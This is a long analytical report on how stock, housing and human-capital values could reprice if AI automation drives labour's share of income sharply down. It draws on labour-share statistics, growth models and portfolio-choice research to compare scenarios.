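# How asset and housing markets might reprice if labour's share of income collapses

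## What labour's share is and how an asset gets its price

The labour share is the part of the value of output that workers receive as wages and benefits. In the United States it is a little over half of what businesses produce, and it has been falling since the early 2000s. The rest goes to profits, interest, rent, taxes, and replacing worn-out buildings and equipment.

Many asset prices depend on that split. A bank that lends against a house expects the borrower to keep earning, and the owner expects the next buyer to have a salary too. Current workers' pay often funds public pensions. A supermarket chain's share price depends on customers having wages to spend. If artificial intelligence (AI) takes over work that people now do for pay, income could move, perhaps quickly, from wages to the owners of capital and land. That could change the prices of assets that depend on people earning wages.

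This report examines such a collapse as a premise, and it may never happen. Economists long thought that the labour share hardly moved. In 1939 John Maynard Keynes called its stability "one of the most surprising, yet best-established, facts" in economic statistics, as quoted in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the US labor share*. That stability did not last, but the share has fallen slowly. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, puts it at 66.2% in late 1960 and 53.7% in early 2026, a fall of 12.5 percentage points in 65 years.

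### Why the measures differ

Labour's share was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the newest official figure, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the lowest in a series that begins in 1947, and just below the 52.8% that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) gave for the second quarter. By a second measure, employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income, which is all the income the economy generates, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). On that measure, 2026 may become the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half.

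The two figures cover different workers. The Bureau's series leaves out government, nonprofits, private households and farms, so it covers about three-quarters of the economy. It includes an estimate for the self-employed, whose income mixes pay for their work with a return on their tools and premises. The 49.6% figure covers all employees, including those in government, but includes nothing for the self-employed.

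That estimate of self-employed workers' pay is a weak point in the measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that they earn as much per hour as the average employee. For 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, this rule gave them more pay than their businesses' entire income, which implied a negative return on their capital. Since then, the rule may have erred in the other direction, by counting too little of their income as pay. DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, estimate that it now treats about half of this income as a return on capital, up from less than a fifth in 1990.

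Tax law also distorts the corporate figures. After the 1986 reform, many American businesses switched to legal forms whose profits are reported on the owners' own tax returns. Part of what had been salary was then recorded as profit, even when the owner did the same work, as a surgeon who owns her practice might. Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2022), in *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share*, reclassified activity into the legal form it would have taken before the reform, which removed one-third of the fall in the corporate labour share between 1978 and 2017.

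DiSalvo and York of the Tax Foundation, a think tank, complain more broadly that commentators count all income that does not go to workers as capital's. They break down a dollar of gross domestic income in the second quarter of 2026 as follows.

| Where the dollar went | Cents |
|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | 41.5 |
| Benefits | 8.9 |
| Profits after tax, interest and rent | nearly 17 |
| Income of the self-employed and partnerships | 6.7 |
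| Depreciation (replacing worn-out capital) | nearly 17 |
| Taxes on production and imports | 7.0 |
| Corporate income tax | 2.8 |

After depreciation and taxes, employees receive 68.3% of the remaining income. That is close to the 69% of the late 1940s and below the roughly 75% of the 1970s, so on this measure the labour share has risen and then fallen back to about where it was. DiSalvo and York are right that "half" overstates what capital gets. But what matters for asset prices is the income that owners can keep, and its share has grown. Clear capital income rose from 17% of net income in 2000 to 22.6% now.

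The choice of measure also changes how far asset incomes could rise. Suppose ten cents of each dollar moved from pay to owners. If everything except employee pay counts as capital's income, that income would rise by a fifth, from about 50 cents to 60. Measured against the 17 cents or so that owners clearly receive now, the same ten cents is a rise of nearly 60%, before tax on the extra profit. Depreciation could reduce that gain, because if computers that last only a few years replace workers, more of each dollar has to be spent on new computers.

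### What the record low shows about AI

Labour's share of income can fall even when pay rises. The economist Jared Bernstein gives the arithmetic in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*: the change in the labour share equals pay growth, minus inflation, minus growth in productivity (output per hour). This is exact when inflation is measured by the prices of what businesses sell, and slightly off when it is measured by consumer prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that, over the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose 0.7% after consumer inflation while productivity rose 2.4%. Labour's share fell despite the small rise in real pay. Hours worked rose 0.2%, so the decline did not come from people losing their work.

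The timing of the fall in labour's share fits poorly with AI as the main cause. Much of the decline came in the 2000s, and DiSalvo and York date the largest recent jump in capital's share to 2020 and 2021, before the current AI tools were on the market. However, Scheid (2026) attributes rising productivity, and the accompanying fall in labour's share, at least partly to AI adoption, and Phillips mentions researchers who think AI is already holding down pay.

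The New York Fed's *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) compares the share's path after the pandemic with its path through earlier recessions and recoveries. The share rose sharply at the onset of the pandemic, then declined and flattened out, much as it did in the downturns before 2000. The paper also separates the decline between 2019 and 2024 into the effect of output moving towards industries that spend less of their income on pay and the effect of falling pay shares within industries. The falls within industries accounted for the whole decline, as they had in the two previous recessions. The paper concludes that there is little evidence of a new phenomenon.

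This does not rule out a role for AI. A firm that replaced clerks with software would also lower the pay share within its industry, so the split does not separate the effect of automation from that of other causes, such as higher profit margins. The industry data also stop in 2024, and AI systems have become far more capable since. The share has fallen further in 2026, but quarterly figures are unreliable. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of third-quarter productivity growth from 3.6% to 4.9% in a single revision. The record low is a starting point, but it does not measure AI's effect and is far from a collapse. At the pace Scheid reported, a drop of 1.2 percentage points in a year, the share would take about 27 years to reach 20%. Estimates from economic models differ on how much faster automation could lower it.

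### From income to price

An asset is worth what its future income is worth today. A dollar that arrives next year is worth less than a dollar in hand, because the dollar in hand can earn a return in the meantime. Investors therefore mark down each future payment by the discount rate, the yearly return they require, once for every year they must wait. For an asset whose income grows at a steady rate for ever, the marked-down payments add up to a short formula:

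**Price = next year's income / (discount rate − growth rate)**

If a share will pay a $5 dividend next year, and investors expect the dividend to grow 2% a year and require a 7% return, the share's price is $5 / (0.07 − 0.02), or $100. Its price-dividend ratio is therefore 20. The same formula applies to a house, where the income is the rent a landlord collects or an owner-occupier avoids paying.

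The discount rate is the riskless interest rate, roughly what a safe government bond pays, plus a risk premium, the extra return investors require for holding an asset that does badly when they are badly off. In this example, the riskless rate is 3% and the premium is 4%. An asset can therefore reprice because of a change in its expected income, the riskless rate or the risk premium.

If next year's payment is $6 instead of $5, the price rises to $120. If the payments grow 3% a year for ever instead of 2%, it rises to $125, so one extra percentage point of permanent growth is worth more than a one-off raise of 20%. But a shift from wages to profits cannot lift growth for ever, because profits cannot exceed total income. If the payments grow 7% a year up to the tenth and 2% a year after that, the share is worth about $142. Using 7% in the formula as the permanent growth rate would mean dividing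 by zero, and claims that AI makes some company worth almost any price can rest on this mistake.

If the riskless rate rises from 3% to 4% and everything else stays as it was at the start, the price drops to $83. If growth also rises by one point, the two changes cancel and the price returns to $100. An AI boom that raises growth and interest rates together could therefore leave the price unchanged. The interest rate may also change when the labour share does. Cho and Williams (2026), in *The R*–Labor Share Nexus*, point out that the US labour share and the natural rate of interest, the rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy, have both declined over the past quarter century. In their model, the structural changes that move the natural rate also move the labour share.

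The risk premium depends on when an asset pays as well as on how much. People buy fire insurance although on average they get back less than they put in, because the money comes when their house has burned down. Shares have usually done the opposite. They tend to fall in recessions, when jobs are also at risk, so buyers want a premium for holding them. In the example, lowering the premium from 4% to 3% raises the price from $100 to $125 with no change in expected income. If shares came to pay best in the years when wages collapsed, workers would have a reason to accept a lower premium on them.

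### Higher prices or more assets

Total wealth can grow because existing assets rise in price or because there are more of them. A town with 1,000 houses worth $300,000 each has $300 million of housing wealth. If prices rise by 20%, the total becomes $360 million, the owners are richer, and young families need a bigger mortgage to buy. If builders instead add 200 houses at the old price, the total also becomes $360 million, but no existing house has gained value and 200 more households have somewhere to live.

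Any forecast that AI will make a country's capital more valuable has the same ambiguity. AI capital means computers, models and robots that do tasks paid workers would otherwise do, and firms can build more of most kinds. When a server earns far more than it costs to make, companies order more servers until the extra earnings shrink, so the new wealth is mainly a larger stock of machines. But nobody can make more city-centre land, so higher demand raises its price. Shares in a company with a lasting lead over its rivals are somewhere in between.

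Stock indices mix the two together. If a company retains $10 of profit a share and buys equipment worth $10, the share should rise by about $10, making the shareholder richer even though no machine has become more expensive. In *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, Long (2026) argues that shareholders have gained less than headlines suggest. Between early 2015 and early 2026, after-tax corporate profits rose 113% and wages and salaries 68%, but dividends and interest rose only 52%. Companies kept most of the extra profit, and these undistributed earnings grew 168%. Long's argument is fair about the cash shareholders received, but it doesn't show that they missed out, because the profits a company keeps still belong to them.

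### A household's balance sheet

For most working people, the largest asset is their human wealth, the present value of their future labour income, though it appears on no financial statement. In a hypothetical household, the only earner is 40, will make $80,000 next year and will work for 25 years. If pay grows 1% a year after inflation and the discount rate is 5%, those earnings are worth about $1.24 million today, before tax.

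| Item | Value today | How it depends on wages |
|---|---|---|
| Future earnings | $1,240,000 | They are wages |
| Home | $400,000 | Local buyers borrow against their pay |
| Mortgage | −$250,000 | The payments come out of pay and stay the same if pay falls |
| Pension account | $150,000 | Contributions come out of pay; the fund holds shares and bonds |
| Other shares | $30,000 | Companies sell to wage earners, but profit when their wage bill falls |

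The household also expects a public pension, which in a pay-as-you-go system comes from the contributions of whoever is working at the time.

Suppose that pay shrinks 3% a year instead of growing 1%. Even if nobody loses a job and next year's salary is still $80,000, the value of the household's future earnings falls by $380,000, to about $860,000. That loss is larger than all its other wealth, which is $330,000 after the mortgage. To make up for it, the shares and the pension account would have to more than triple in value, assuming the house keeps its price while other people's pay in the town is shrinking too. Official wealth statistics would include the gain on the shares but not the loss on future earnings, because they do not count future pay as an asset.

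## How far automation could cut labour's share, and what happens to wages

Machines have been taking over human work for about two centuries, yet workers still receive roughly half of what businesses produce. The usual explanation is that capital and labour have been complements. A loom or a lorry was little use without someone to run it, so each new machine made workers scarcer and raised their pay.

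Economists measure how easily one can stand in for the other by the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise 1% relative to the cost of using capital, the elasticity is the percentage by which firms increase their capital per worker. It also determines who gains as capital accumulates:

**Capital income / labour income is proportional to (capital / labour)^(1 − 1/elasticity)**

Suppose labour's share is 53% and capital per worker doubles while technology stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5, the return on each machine falls by three-quarters relative to the wage. There are twice as many machines, so their owners' income halves relative to workers' income, and labour's share rises to 69%. With an elasticity of 2, the return falls by only 29% relative to the wage, and labour's share drops to 44%. With an elasticity of 1, the share does not change.

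Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are below 1. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, cite a range of 0.4 to 0.6 from a survey of the research, and 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing. But these estimates come from data on machines that needed people. An AI system that could do an accountant's whole job would be a near-perfect substitute for the accountant, and data on earlier machines cannot show how high the elasticity would then go.

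Automation can also cut labour's share even if the elasticity stays low, because it moves tasks from workers to machines. When a warehouse buys robots that pick orders, the pickers have to compete for the work that remains, which holds down pay (the displacement effect). But cheaper picking also lets the warehouse sell more, so it needs more drivers (the productivity effect). Which effect is larger varies between models. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026), AI raises the wage unless workers and AI are much closer substitutes than standard estimates imply. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), if tasks are strong complements, the two effects cancel exactly in the long run and wages stagnate.

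### When computers can do all the essential work

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) makes the most direct argument that labour's share would go to zero. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that computers can do any valuable work given enough computing power (compute), and that compute keeps growing without limit. He uses "bottleneck work" for work that has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, such as producing energy or food. Other work, perhaps hospitality or the arts, can stay at its present scale without slowing growth.

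The number of people is limited, so an economy that keeps growing must eventually use compute for all the work essential to growth. From then on, a worker's value to a firm is the cost of the compute she saves. If the compute needed to do an accountant's job rents for $30,000 a year, no firm will pay an accountant more than that. People may keep the non-essential jobs, but they earn less than the compute to replace them would cost, because otherwise firms would automate those jobs too. Wages therefore stop rising with output, and as compute multiplies, nearly all income goes to those who own it.

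This result has no date. Restrepo puts the economy's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18, so eight billion brains still have at least 80,000 times the computers' capacity. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would take 16 to 23 years to match the brains, and even then labour's share could be as high as a half. The shift would come sooner if AI could do jobs with fewer operations than a brain uses. The capacity figure is also from 2023.

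Restrepo also finds that total wages would not fall below their pre-AGI level. If they did, workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and earn more. This argument assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, but workers in such a zone would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. The result also applies only to workers as a group, so some could still earn less than before. Wages adjust gradually if a shortage of compute holds automation back, but if compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, a profession's pay can drop suddenly when software becomes able to do the profession's last remaining task.

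### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, are less reassuring about wages. They rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines become able to do more demanding tasks over time. While machines can do few tasks, capital is plentiful relative to its uses and labour is scarce, so automation raises pay. Later, too many workers compete for too few remaining tasks, and the wage falls to the return on a machine. More investment delays this fall by keeping workers scarce relative to machines for longer.

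Wages can rise as automation spreads and then fall abruptly. In one calculation, with ten times as much capital as labour and strongly complementary tasks, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks. They then fall by some 85% as that share goes from about 83% to 91%. Rising wages in the early years would therefore be poor evidence that they won't fall later.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

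| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail stays human | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

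In the baseline AGI scenario, output growth settles at 18% a year. This assumes that, under full automation, each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year. Bond and Kremens infer from US data only that the figure is at least 11 cents, so the 18% deserves little weight. The shape of the wage path is more robust, because full automation brings wages down to the same level however much people save.

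That level is what workers would earn in the model with no automation, which makes the result compatible with Restrepo's. His starting economy has no compute, so his floor is what people can produce without it. Workers today earn far more than they could without machines, and they could lose the difference.

The outlook for wages is worse if production also depends on a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. When Korinek and Suh add such a resource and give it 10% of output, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about 10 years. Automated research could raise wages by making everything more productive, including the remaining workers.

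Bond and Kremens turn the race into a condition that can be compared with data. In their model some tasks remain human at every date, but the fraction shrinks towards zero. In the long run all national income goes to capital owners if

**automation rate > (1 − elasticity) × (output per dollar of capital − cost of holding capital − savers' impatience)**

The automation rate is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The bracket measures how fast capital can accumulate, because people save more when capital is productive, it depreciates slowly and they are willing to wait for returns. The November 2024 draft puts capital's productivity at 11.1% or more, depreciation at 4.3% and the rate at which people discount the future at 2%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the threshold is therefore at least 2.4% a year.

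The paper bases its estimate of the actual rate on the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 projection that AI would disrupt tasks worth about 5% of GDP within ten years. Labour receives about 60% of GDP on the paper's measure, so this is a twelfth of the work people still do, or 0.9% a year. That is well below the threshold, but AI has become far more capable since 2024, and the margin is not enormous. If AI took over tasks worth about 13% of GDP in ten years, the rate would reach 2.4%.

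Bond and Kremens also let people differ in how much they can earn on capital, because some have lower costs, better advice or access to better investments. They cite an estimated gap of close to three percentage points a year between what the richest 0.01% of Americans and the bottom 99.9% earn on fixed-income assets such as bonds. Over 30 years, $10,000 grows to about $43,000 at 5% but only $18,000 at 2%. When automation is fast enough, workers in the model buy capital to protect themselves and eventually live almost entirely on its income, but they fall ever further behind owners who earn higher returns. Poor returns can also make the collapse of labour's share more likely, because workers who earn little on their savings work longer hours to compensate, and the extra labour pushes wages down. Even so, workers' consumption keeps growing in this model while their share of income goes to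 zero.

### Work that stays human

All these results depend on machines eventually doing nearly every essential task. If there is an essential task machines can't do, the people who do it become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. This is how wages keep rising in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario. New kinds of work could also limit the fall in labour's share. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share settles at about 40% if automation creates no new human tasks, and at about 60% if new tasks fully make up for the lost ones.

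Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, show that labour's share can vanish even if some sectors still rely on human workers at every date. Workers can keep moving into those sectors, but this preserves labour's share only if demand keeps shifting towards what they make, and in general it does not shift far enough.

Labour might keep a large share of income despite extensive automation if people want some things because a person made them. Philip Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, makes the best case for this idea. Trammell imagines consumers who can live well on machine-made goods alone and have only a mild liking for human performances. As machines multiply, another machine-made good adds almost nothing to their lives, while the number of performers stays the same. Spending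 therefore moves towards the performers, and labour's share rises towards 100%. This can happen even if robots build all the other robots, because labour only has to remain scarce in what people consume. Standard models tend to leave out this possibility because they treat consumer goods and machines as one product and assume that people divide their spending in the same way however rich they become.

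Trammell nevertheless expects human-made goods to slow the fall in labour's share without reversing it. Other things will stay scarce too, such as minerals and natural beaches, and could absorb the spending instead. People's time is also limited, so a passenger who finds a robot taxi more pleasant would not choose a human driver even if the ride were free. His strongest objection is that companies keep inventing new products. Coca-Cola's original drink had over half of US soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth today, because rivals developed hundreds of alternatives rather than making more of one. He also cites the economist Joachim Hubmer's finding that richer Americans spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. Labour's share still fell as the country grew richer, because new technology created more uses for capital.

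The soda comparison is not conclusive, because a new drink can taste better than Coke but a robot cannot be a human violinist. Trammell grants that people pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers. A bigger problem is that the market is currently small. Pay in arts, entertainment and recreation is less than 0.6% of US GDP, so it would have to grow more than thirtyfold relative to the economy to support a labour share of 20% by itself. Teaching and nursing would add a great deal if people kept insisting on humans for those jobs. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as judge or priest, and Korinek and Suh find that enough of these would keep wages growing. But in their simulation of a government that slows automation to maximise wage growth, output eventually becomes a tiny fraction of what it could have been.

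*Capital in the 22nd Century*, which Trammell wrote with Dwarkesh Patel, argues that if labour's share did approach zero, inequality could become extreme without a heavy global tax on capital.

### A smaller share of a larger output

Pay can rise while labour's share falls, as it did in the United States over the past year. The wage bill, or total pay, is output multiplied by labour's share, so it grows only if output grows faster than the share shrinks. The three paths used here and in later sections illustrate how the wage bill changes with different rates of output growth and decline in labour's share, but they are not forecasts. Each path starts with output of 100, of which workers receive 53, and all figures are adjusted for inflation.

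| Path | Labour share | Output growth | Final output | Final wage bill | Change in wage bill | Change in all other income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow path | 53% to 40% in 20 years | 4% a year | 219 | 88 | +65% | +180% |
| Fast path | 53% to 20% in 10 years | 6% a year | 179 | 36 | −32% | +205% |
| Fast path with slow growth | 53% to 20% in 10 years | 2% a year | 122 | 24 | −54% | +107% |

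On the slow path, labour's share falls by 13 points in 20 years, about as far as it fell in the United States over the past 65 years. It ends at the level where the share settles in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* if no new human tasks appear. Workers as a group are still much better off. On the fast path, the share shrinks by about 9% a year, so total wages fall even though the economy grows by 6% a year. The economy would have to grow by about 10% a year for the whole decade to keep total wages flat. All other income, which includes taxes and depreciation, triples on this path.

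Bond and Kremens's equations give a rough idea of how fast automation would have to proceed on each path. With an elasticity of 0.5, constant hours and no other gains in workers' productivity, machines would take over about 2.7% of the remaining human tasks a year on the slow path and nearly 8% on the fast path. Those rates are three times and almost nine times the rate Bond and Kremens derived from Acemoglu's estimate.

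The same machines would raise growth and reduce labour's share. Growth of 18% a year would nearly double the wage bill over ten years even if labour's share fell to 20%. But in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages collapse as growth rises to that rate, because labour's share falls far below 20%.

The wage bill also doesn't show how the loss is spread among workers. A 32% fall could mean that everyone's pay falls by about a third, or that about a third of workers lose their jobs and the rest earn what they did before. Average pay also depends on the number of workers. If that number grew 1% a year on the slow path, average pay would rise by about 36% over the 20 years, not 65%.

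## Human capital as an asset that cannot be sold

A worker's skills, which economists call human capital, are an asset much like a rented flat, because they bring in income every year for decades. But while a landlord who expects rents to fall can sell the flat, an accountant who expects AI to take over accounting cannot sell her next 30 years of pay. This is because courts will not force her to work for the buyer, and once she had the money she would have little reason to work hard.

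Most workers have only one career, so they cannot spread the risk to their earnings the way a shareholder can by owning part of 500 companies. Unemployment insurance covers some months without a job, but nobody sells insurance against the disappearance of a profession. Economists call markets incomplete when people face a risk that no available insurance or asset covers.

Suppose the accountant is 35, will earn $80,000 next year and will work for 30 years, with pay growing 1% a year. At a discount rate of 5%, her human wealth is

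**$80,000 / (0.05 − 0.01) × [1 − (1.01 / 1.05)^30] = about $1.38 million**

The first part of the formula gives the value of income that grows for ever, and the bracket removes the years after she retires. If there is also a 3% chance each year that her wage ends for good, she has a 97% chance of receiving next year's pay but only a 40% chance of receiving the last year's. Weighted by these chances, her future pay is worth about $0.97 million. That is about $410,000, or 30%, less than before, although her salary and market prices have not changed.

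The loss depends on what she could do next and how many years she has left to work. If she could always find another job at half the pay, her loss would be 15%. A colleague with the same salary and ten years left to work would lose 14%, because he would earn most of his pay before the risk had built up.

### What a career is worth to the person who has it

These figures include the pay she can expect to lose but make no deduction for uncertainty. The traditional way to value a career is to discount expected pay at a fixed interest rate. In *The Money Value of a Man*, Huggett and Kaplan (2012) trace this method back to at least 1853. They argue that it overstates what the career is worth to her, because an extra dollar matters most when she has lost her job, which is when her human capital pays least. They instead use the price at which she would neither buy nor sell shares in her own future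 pay if she could trade them.

In the simplest version of their model, all changes in pay are permanent and the worker has no savings. Its assumptions imply a short rule:

**Worker's discount rate = riskless rate + risk aversion × variance of yearly changes in pay**

Risk aversion measures how strongly she dislikes uncertainty. If it is 2 and her pay typically changes by 20% a year, the rule adds 2 × 0.2², or 8 percentage points. At a riskless rate of 1%, 45 years of pay that is flat on average is worth 36 years' salary. At her own rate, it is worth only about 10 years' salary.

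Huggett and Kaplan (2015), in *How Large is the Stock Component of Human Capital?*, apply a fuller version to the earnings of American men, after taxes and including public pensions. They too get values far below those from discounting at the riskless rate, mainly because of the risk of lasting shocks to individual pay. Without these shocks, human wealth early in a career would be more than three times as high, while removing temporary shocks makes little difference. Losing a profession to AI would be a lasting shock, so a worker who thinks it possible should mark down the value of her future pay by more than the expected loss. The estimates of individual risk use earnings from 1967 to 1996, so they cannot show how much larger the markdown should be.

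Huggett and Kaplan also split the value of human wealth into a part that moves with the stock market, a part that behaves like a safe bond, and a remainder unrelated to either. The stock-like part averages less than 35% of the total at every age, and less than 20% for men with a college degree.

### What everyone's pay is worth together

Estimates for the whole country are much higher. In *The Wealth-Consumption Ratio*, Lustig, Van Nieuwerburgh and Verdelhan (2013) value a claim to all future US consumption, using stock and bond prices to estimate the return investors would require to hold it. That return is about 3.5% a year, and consumption grows 2.3% a year. The price formula then gives total wealth of 1 / (0.0351 − 0.0231), or 83 times a year's consumption. In 2011 this was $3.5 million per person in 2005 dollars, and 92% of it was human wealth.

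Much of the gap between the national figure and the individual estimates arises because the national figure includes the pay of people who are not yet born. Lustig and colleagues put the first 35 years of the national figure, roughly one career, at about $1 million. They also assume that pay grows 2.3% a year, whereas Huggett and Kaplan assume no general growth in earnings.

The other difference is that a claim to everyone's pay is much safer than a claim to one person's, because the national total hardly changes when one accountant loses her job and another gets promoted. Lustig and colleagues estimate that investors would want a risk premium of only 2.3% on all human wealth, compared with 6.4% on shares.

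If people could pool the risks of their careers, their human wealth would therefore be more valuable. Pooling would protect accountants if AI replaced them and spared nurses, but it would not help if pay fell in most occupations at once. The national estimate values human wealth at 93 times a year's pay, but that multiple would drop to about 48 if pay across the economy grew one percentage point more slowly for ever.

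In estimates covering 1952 to 2011, interest rates moved this wealth far more than the stock market did. Returns on total wealth had a correlation of 94% with returns on five-year government bonds and 27% with returns on shares. When real interest rates rose between 1979 and 1981, total wealth fell by an estimated $318,000 per person. In the crash of 2007 to 2009, stock market wealth per person fell 65% while total wealth rose 11%. Human wealth looks like a bond in these estimates, but only because pay grew fairly steadily over the period.

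### Inferring the value of pay from what people spend

A worker choosing investments needs to know whether her human wealth falls when shares rise or when they fall. Nobody can observe the price of human wealth, so Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh (2005), in *The Returns on Human Capital*, infer it from consumption. They treat the country as a single household that owns financial wealth and human wealth, with human wealth making up about 70% of the total. When the household unexpectedly becomes richer, it should spend more. In the simplest case it raises spending by the same percentage as its wealth:

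**Surprise in consumption = 0.3 × surprise return on financial wealth + 0.7 × surprise return on human wealth**

Consumption and financial returns are in the data, so the equation can be solved for the return on human wealth. The paper's figures for 1947 to 2004 imply that when the value of US companies unexpectedly rose by 10%, consumption rose by only about 0.14%. The financial gain alone should have raised consumption by 3%, so human wealth must have lost about 4% of its value at the same time.

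The main version of the calculation also allows for news about future returns. In this version, the correlation between returns on human wealth and returns on companies' shares and debt is −0.83, and the correlation with returns on shares alone is −0.44. The result holds when Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh add housing to the household's wealth. They also consider other reasons why consumption might barely respond to the stock market, such as habit and limits on borrowing, and find that most of these don't help or make the puzzle worse. The published version, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh (2008), reports the same negative relationship regardless of how willing people are to shift spending between years.

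Human wealth can fall even when pay does not, because people may discount the same pay at a higher rate. The negative result is therefore not evidence that pay falls when companies do well. In the data, good returns on companies came with slightly better news about pay (a correlation of 0.34). The result is negative because the calculation attributes the unexplained remainder to a higher discount rate on human wealth. Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh call this remainder "to some extent a measure of our ignorance".

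The direct evidence on incomes is weak and not much use to a worker worried about her salary. News about future pay has a correlation of −0.10 with news about payments to shareholders and lenders together, and +0.12 with news about dividends alone.

### If wages eventually follow dividends

Other economists reach the opposite conclusion by looking further ahead. Baxter and Jermann (1997), in *The International Diversification Puzzle Is Worse Than You Think*, note that labour income and capital income do not grow closely in step within a country, but find that the returns on human and physical capital are very highly correlated in four rich countries. Both can be true if wages catch up with profits after a delay. Higher profits today are then a sign of higher wages in ten years' time, which raises the present value of a worker's future earnings.

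On this view, a worker already has a large stake in the national economy through her job, so she should bet against the country's stock market. She could do this by selling short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, at a profit if the price has fallen. Baxter and Jermann calculate that hedging a country's human capital would require a short position of about 1.5 times the value of its stock market.

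Benzoni, Collin-Dufresne and Goldstein (2007), in *Portfolio Choice over the Life-Cycle*, work out what this means at different ages. They assume that wages and dividends are cointegrated: the ratio between them can drift for a while, but it keeps returning to a normal level. In their main case,

**Yearly change in the gap = −0.15 × gap + random shocks**

where the gap is how far the ratio of wages to dividends is from normal, in logarithms. If dividends jump, wages close half the gap in a little under five years. A 25-year-old has decades in which to benefit, so her human wealth behaves like shares, and she should sell the market short. At 62 there is too little time for wages to catch up, and future pay behaves more like a bond. Investment in shares should peak six or seven years before retirement. The advice to the young depends on their being fairly cautious, however, and less risk-averse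 workers in the model invest heavily in shares.

Statistical support for cointegration is mixed. Benzoni and colleagues find it in data from 1929 to 2004, but not in the years after the Second World War alone. They argue that if wages take about 20 years to catch up, 60 years of data contain only about three independent observations. This is a fair defence of cointegration as a possibility, but it also means the data can hardly confirm it. Huggett and Kaplan find very weak evidence of cointegration in earnings since 1967. When they use Benzoni and colleagues' process for wages and dividends in their own model, the share-like part of human wealth stays well below the 50% that Benzoni and colleagues report for young workers.

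### Opposite advice for a worker who fears automation

Suppose the accountant has $100,000 in savings and $1.38 million of human wealth, and wants 40% of the total, about $590,000, to behave like shares. The amount she should invest in shares depends on how much of her human wealth already behaves like them.

| Assumption about her future pay | Shares it is equivalent to | Shares she should hold |
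|---|---|---|
| Its value falls 4% when shares rise 10%, as Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh's figures imply | −$550,000 | $1,140,000 |
| 35% of it is share-like, the top of Huggett and Kaplan's range | $480,000 | $110,000 |
| 50% of it is share-like, as in Benzoni and colleagues' model | $690,000 | −$100,000 |

Under the first assumption, she should put all her savings into shares and borrow to buy more, whereas under the last she should own none and sell $100,000 worth short.

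A collapse of labour's share would break the assumption that wages and dividends are cointegrated, meaning that the ratio between them always returns to normal. Under that assumption, wages cannot permanently fall behind the income of owners. Benzoni and colleagues defend it partly because labour's share could otherwise drift towards zero or one, which they consider implausible. But labour's share does go to zero in Restrepo's model of AGI, so anyone examining that possibility cannot also assume cointegration.

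On the fast path, wages fall from 113% of all other income to 25% in ten years. At Benzoni and colleagues' rate of adjustment, wages would close nearly four-fifths of any gap in that time, but on this path the gap widens throughout. If share prices tripled along with non-wage income, the accountant who had sold $100,000 of shares short would lose about $200,000, while total wages fell by a third.

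The slow path also breaks cointegration, but wages still rise by 65%, so workers and shareholders both gain. The accountant's main risk is news that the economy is on the fast path when everyone had expected the slow one. That news would lower the value of her future pay and raise expected profits, so shares would be useful insurance.

Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh find a negative relationship between returns on human capital and returns on shares. This suggests that shares could hedge workers against automation, but it is weak evidence. Their data come from decades in which labour's share changed little, and the relationship mainly reflects changes in the discount rate rather than in pay. The case for holding shares as a hedge depends on who would receive the income that workers lose and whether share prices already account for it.

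Even if shares are the right hedge, most workers cannot buy enough of them. The accountant cannot borrow a million dollars against her future salary. If she put all her savings into shares and they tripled, she would gain $200,000, about half of what a 3% yearly risk to her job has already cost her. A 25-year-old with no savings has more years of pay to lose and no money to buy shares.

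## Why stocks gain when income moves from wages to profits

Shareholders receive only a small part of what companies produce, so a modest shift of income away from wages makes a large difference to them. *How the Wealth Was Won* (Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson, 2025) reports that US corporations' after-tax profits averaged 12.3% of net value added between 1952 and 2017. Net value added is what companies produce minus the materials they buy and the equipment they wear out. If one percentage point of it moves from wages to after-tax profits, profits rise by about 8%. Workers receive around 70% of net value added, so their pay falls by only about 1.4%.

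The gain is larger when the profit share starts low. In early 1989 the share was 8.9%, so one more percentage point would have raised profits by 11%. By the end of 2017 it was 17.4%, and another point would have raised profits by 6%. Over those years, labour's share of corporate value added fell from 72.7% to 67.7%, which accounts for most of the rise in profits. Foreign subsidiaries contributed much of the rest. Changes in taxes and interest payments almost cancelled out.

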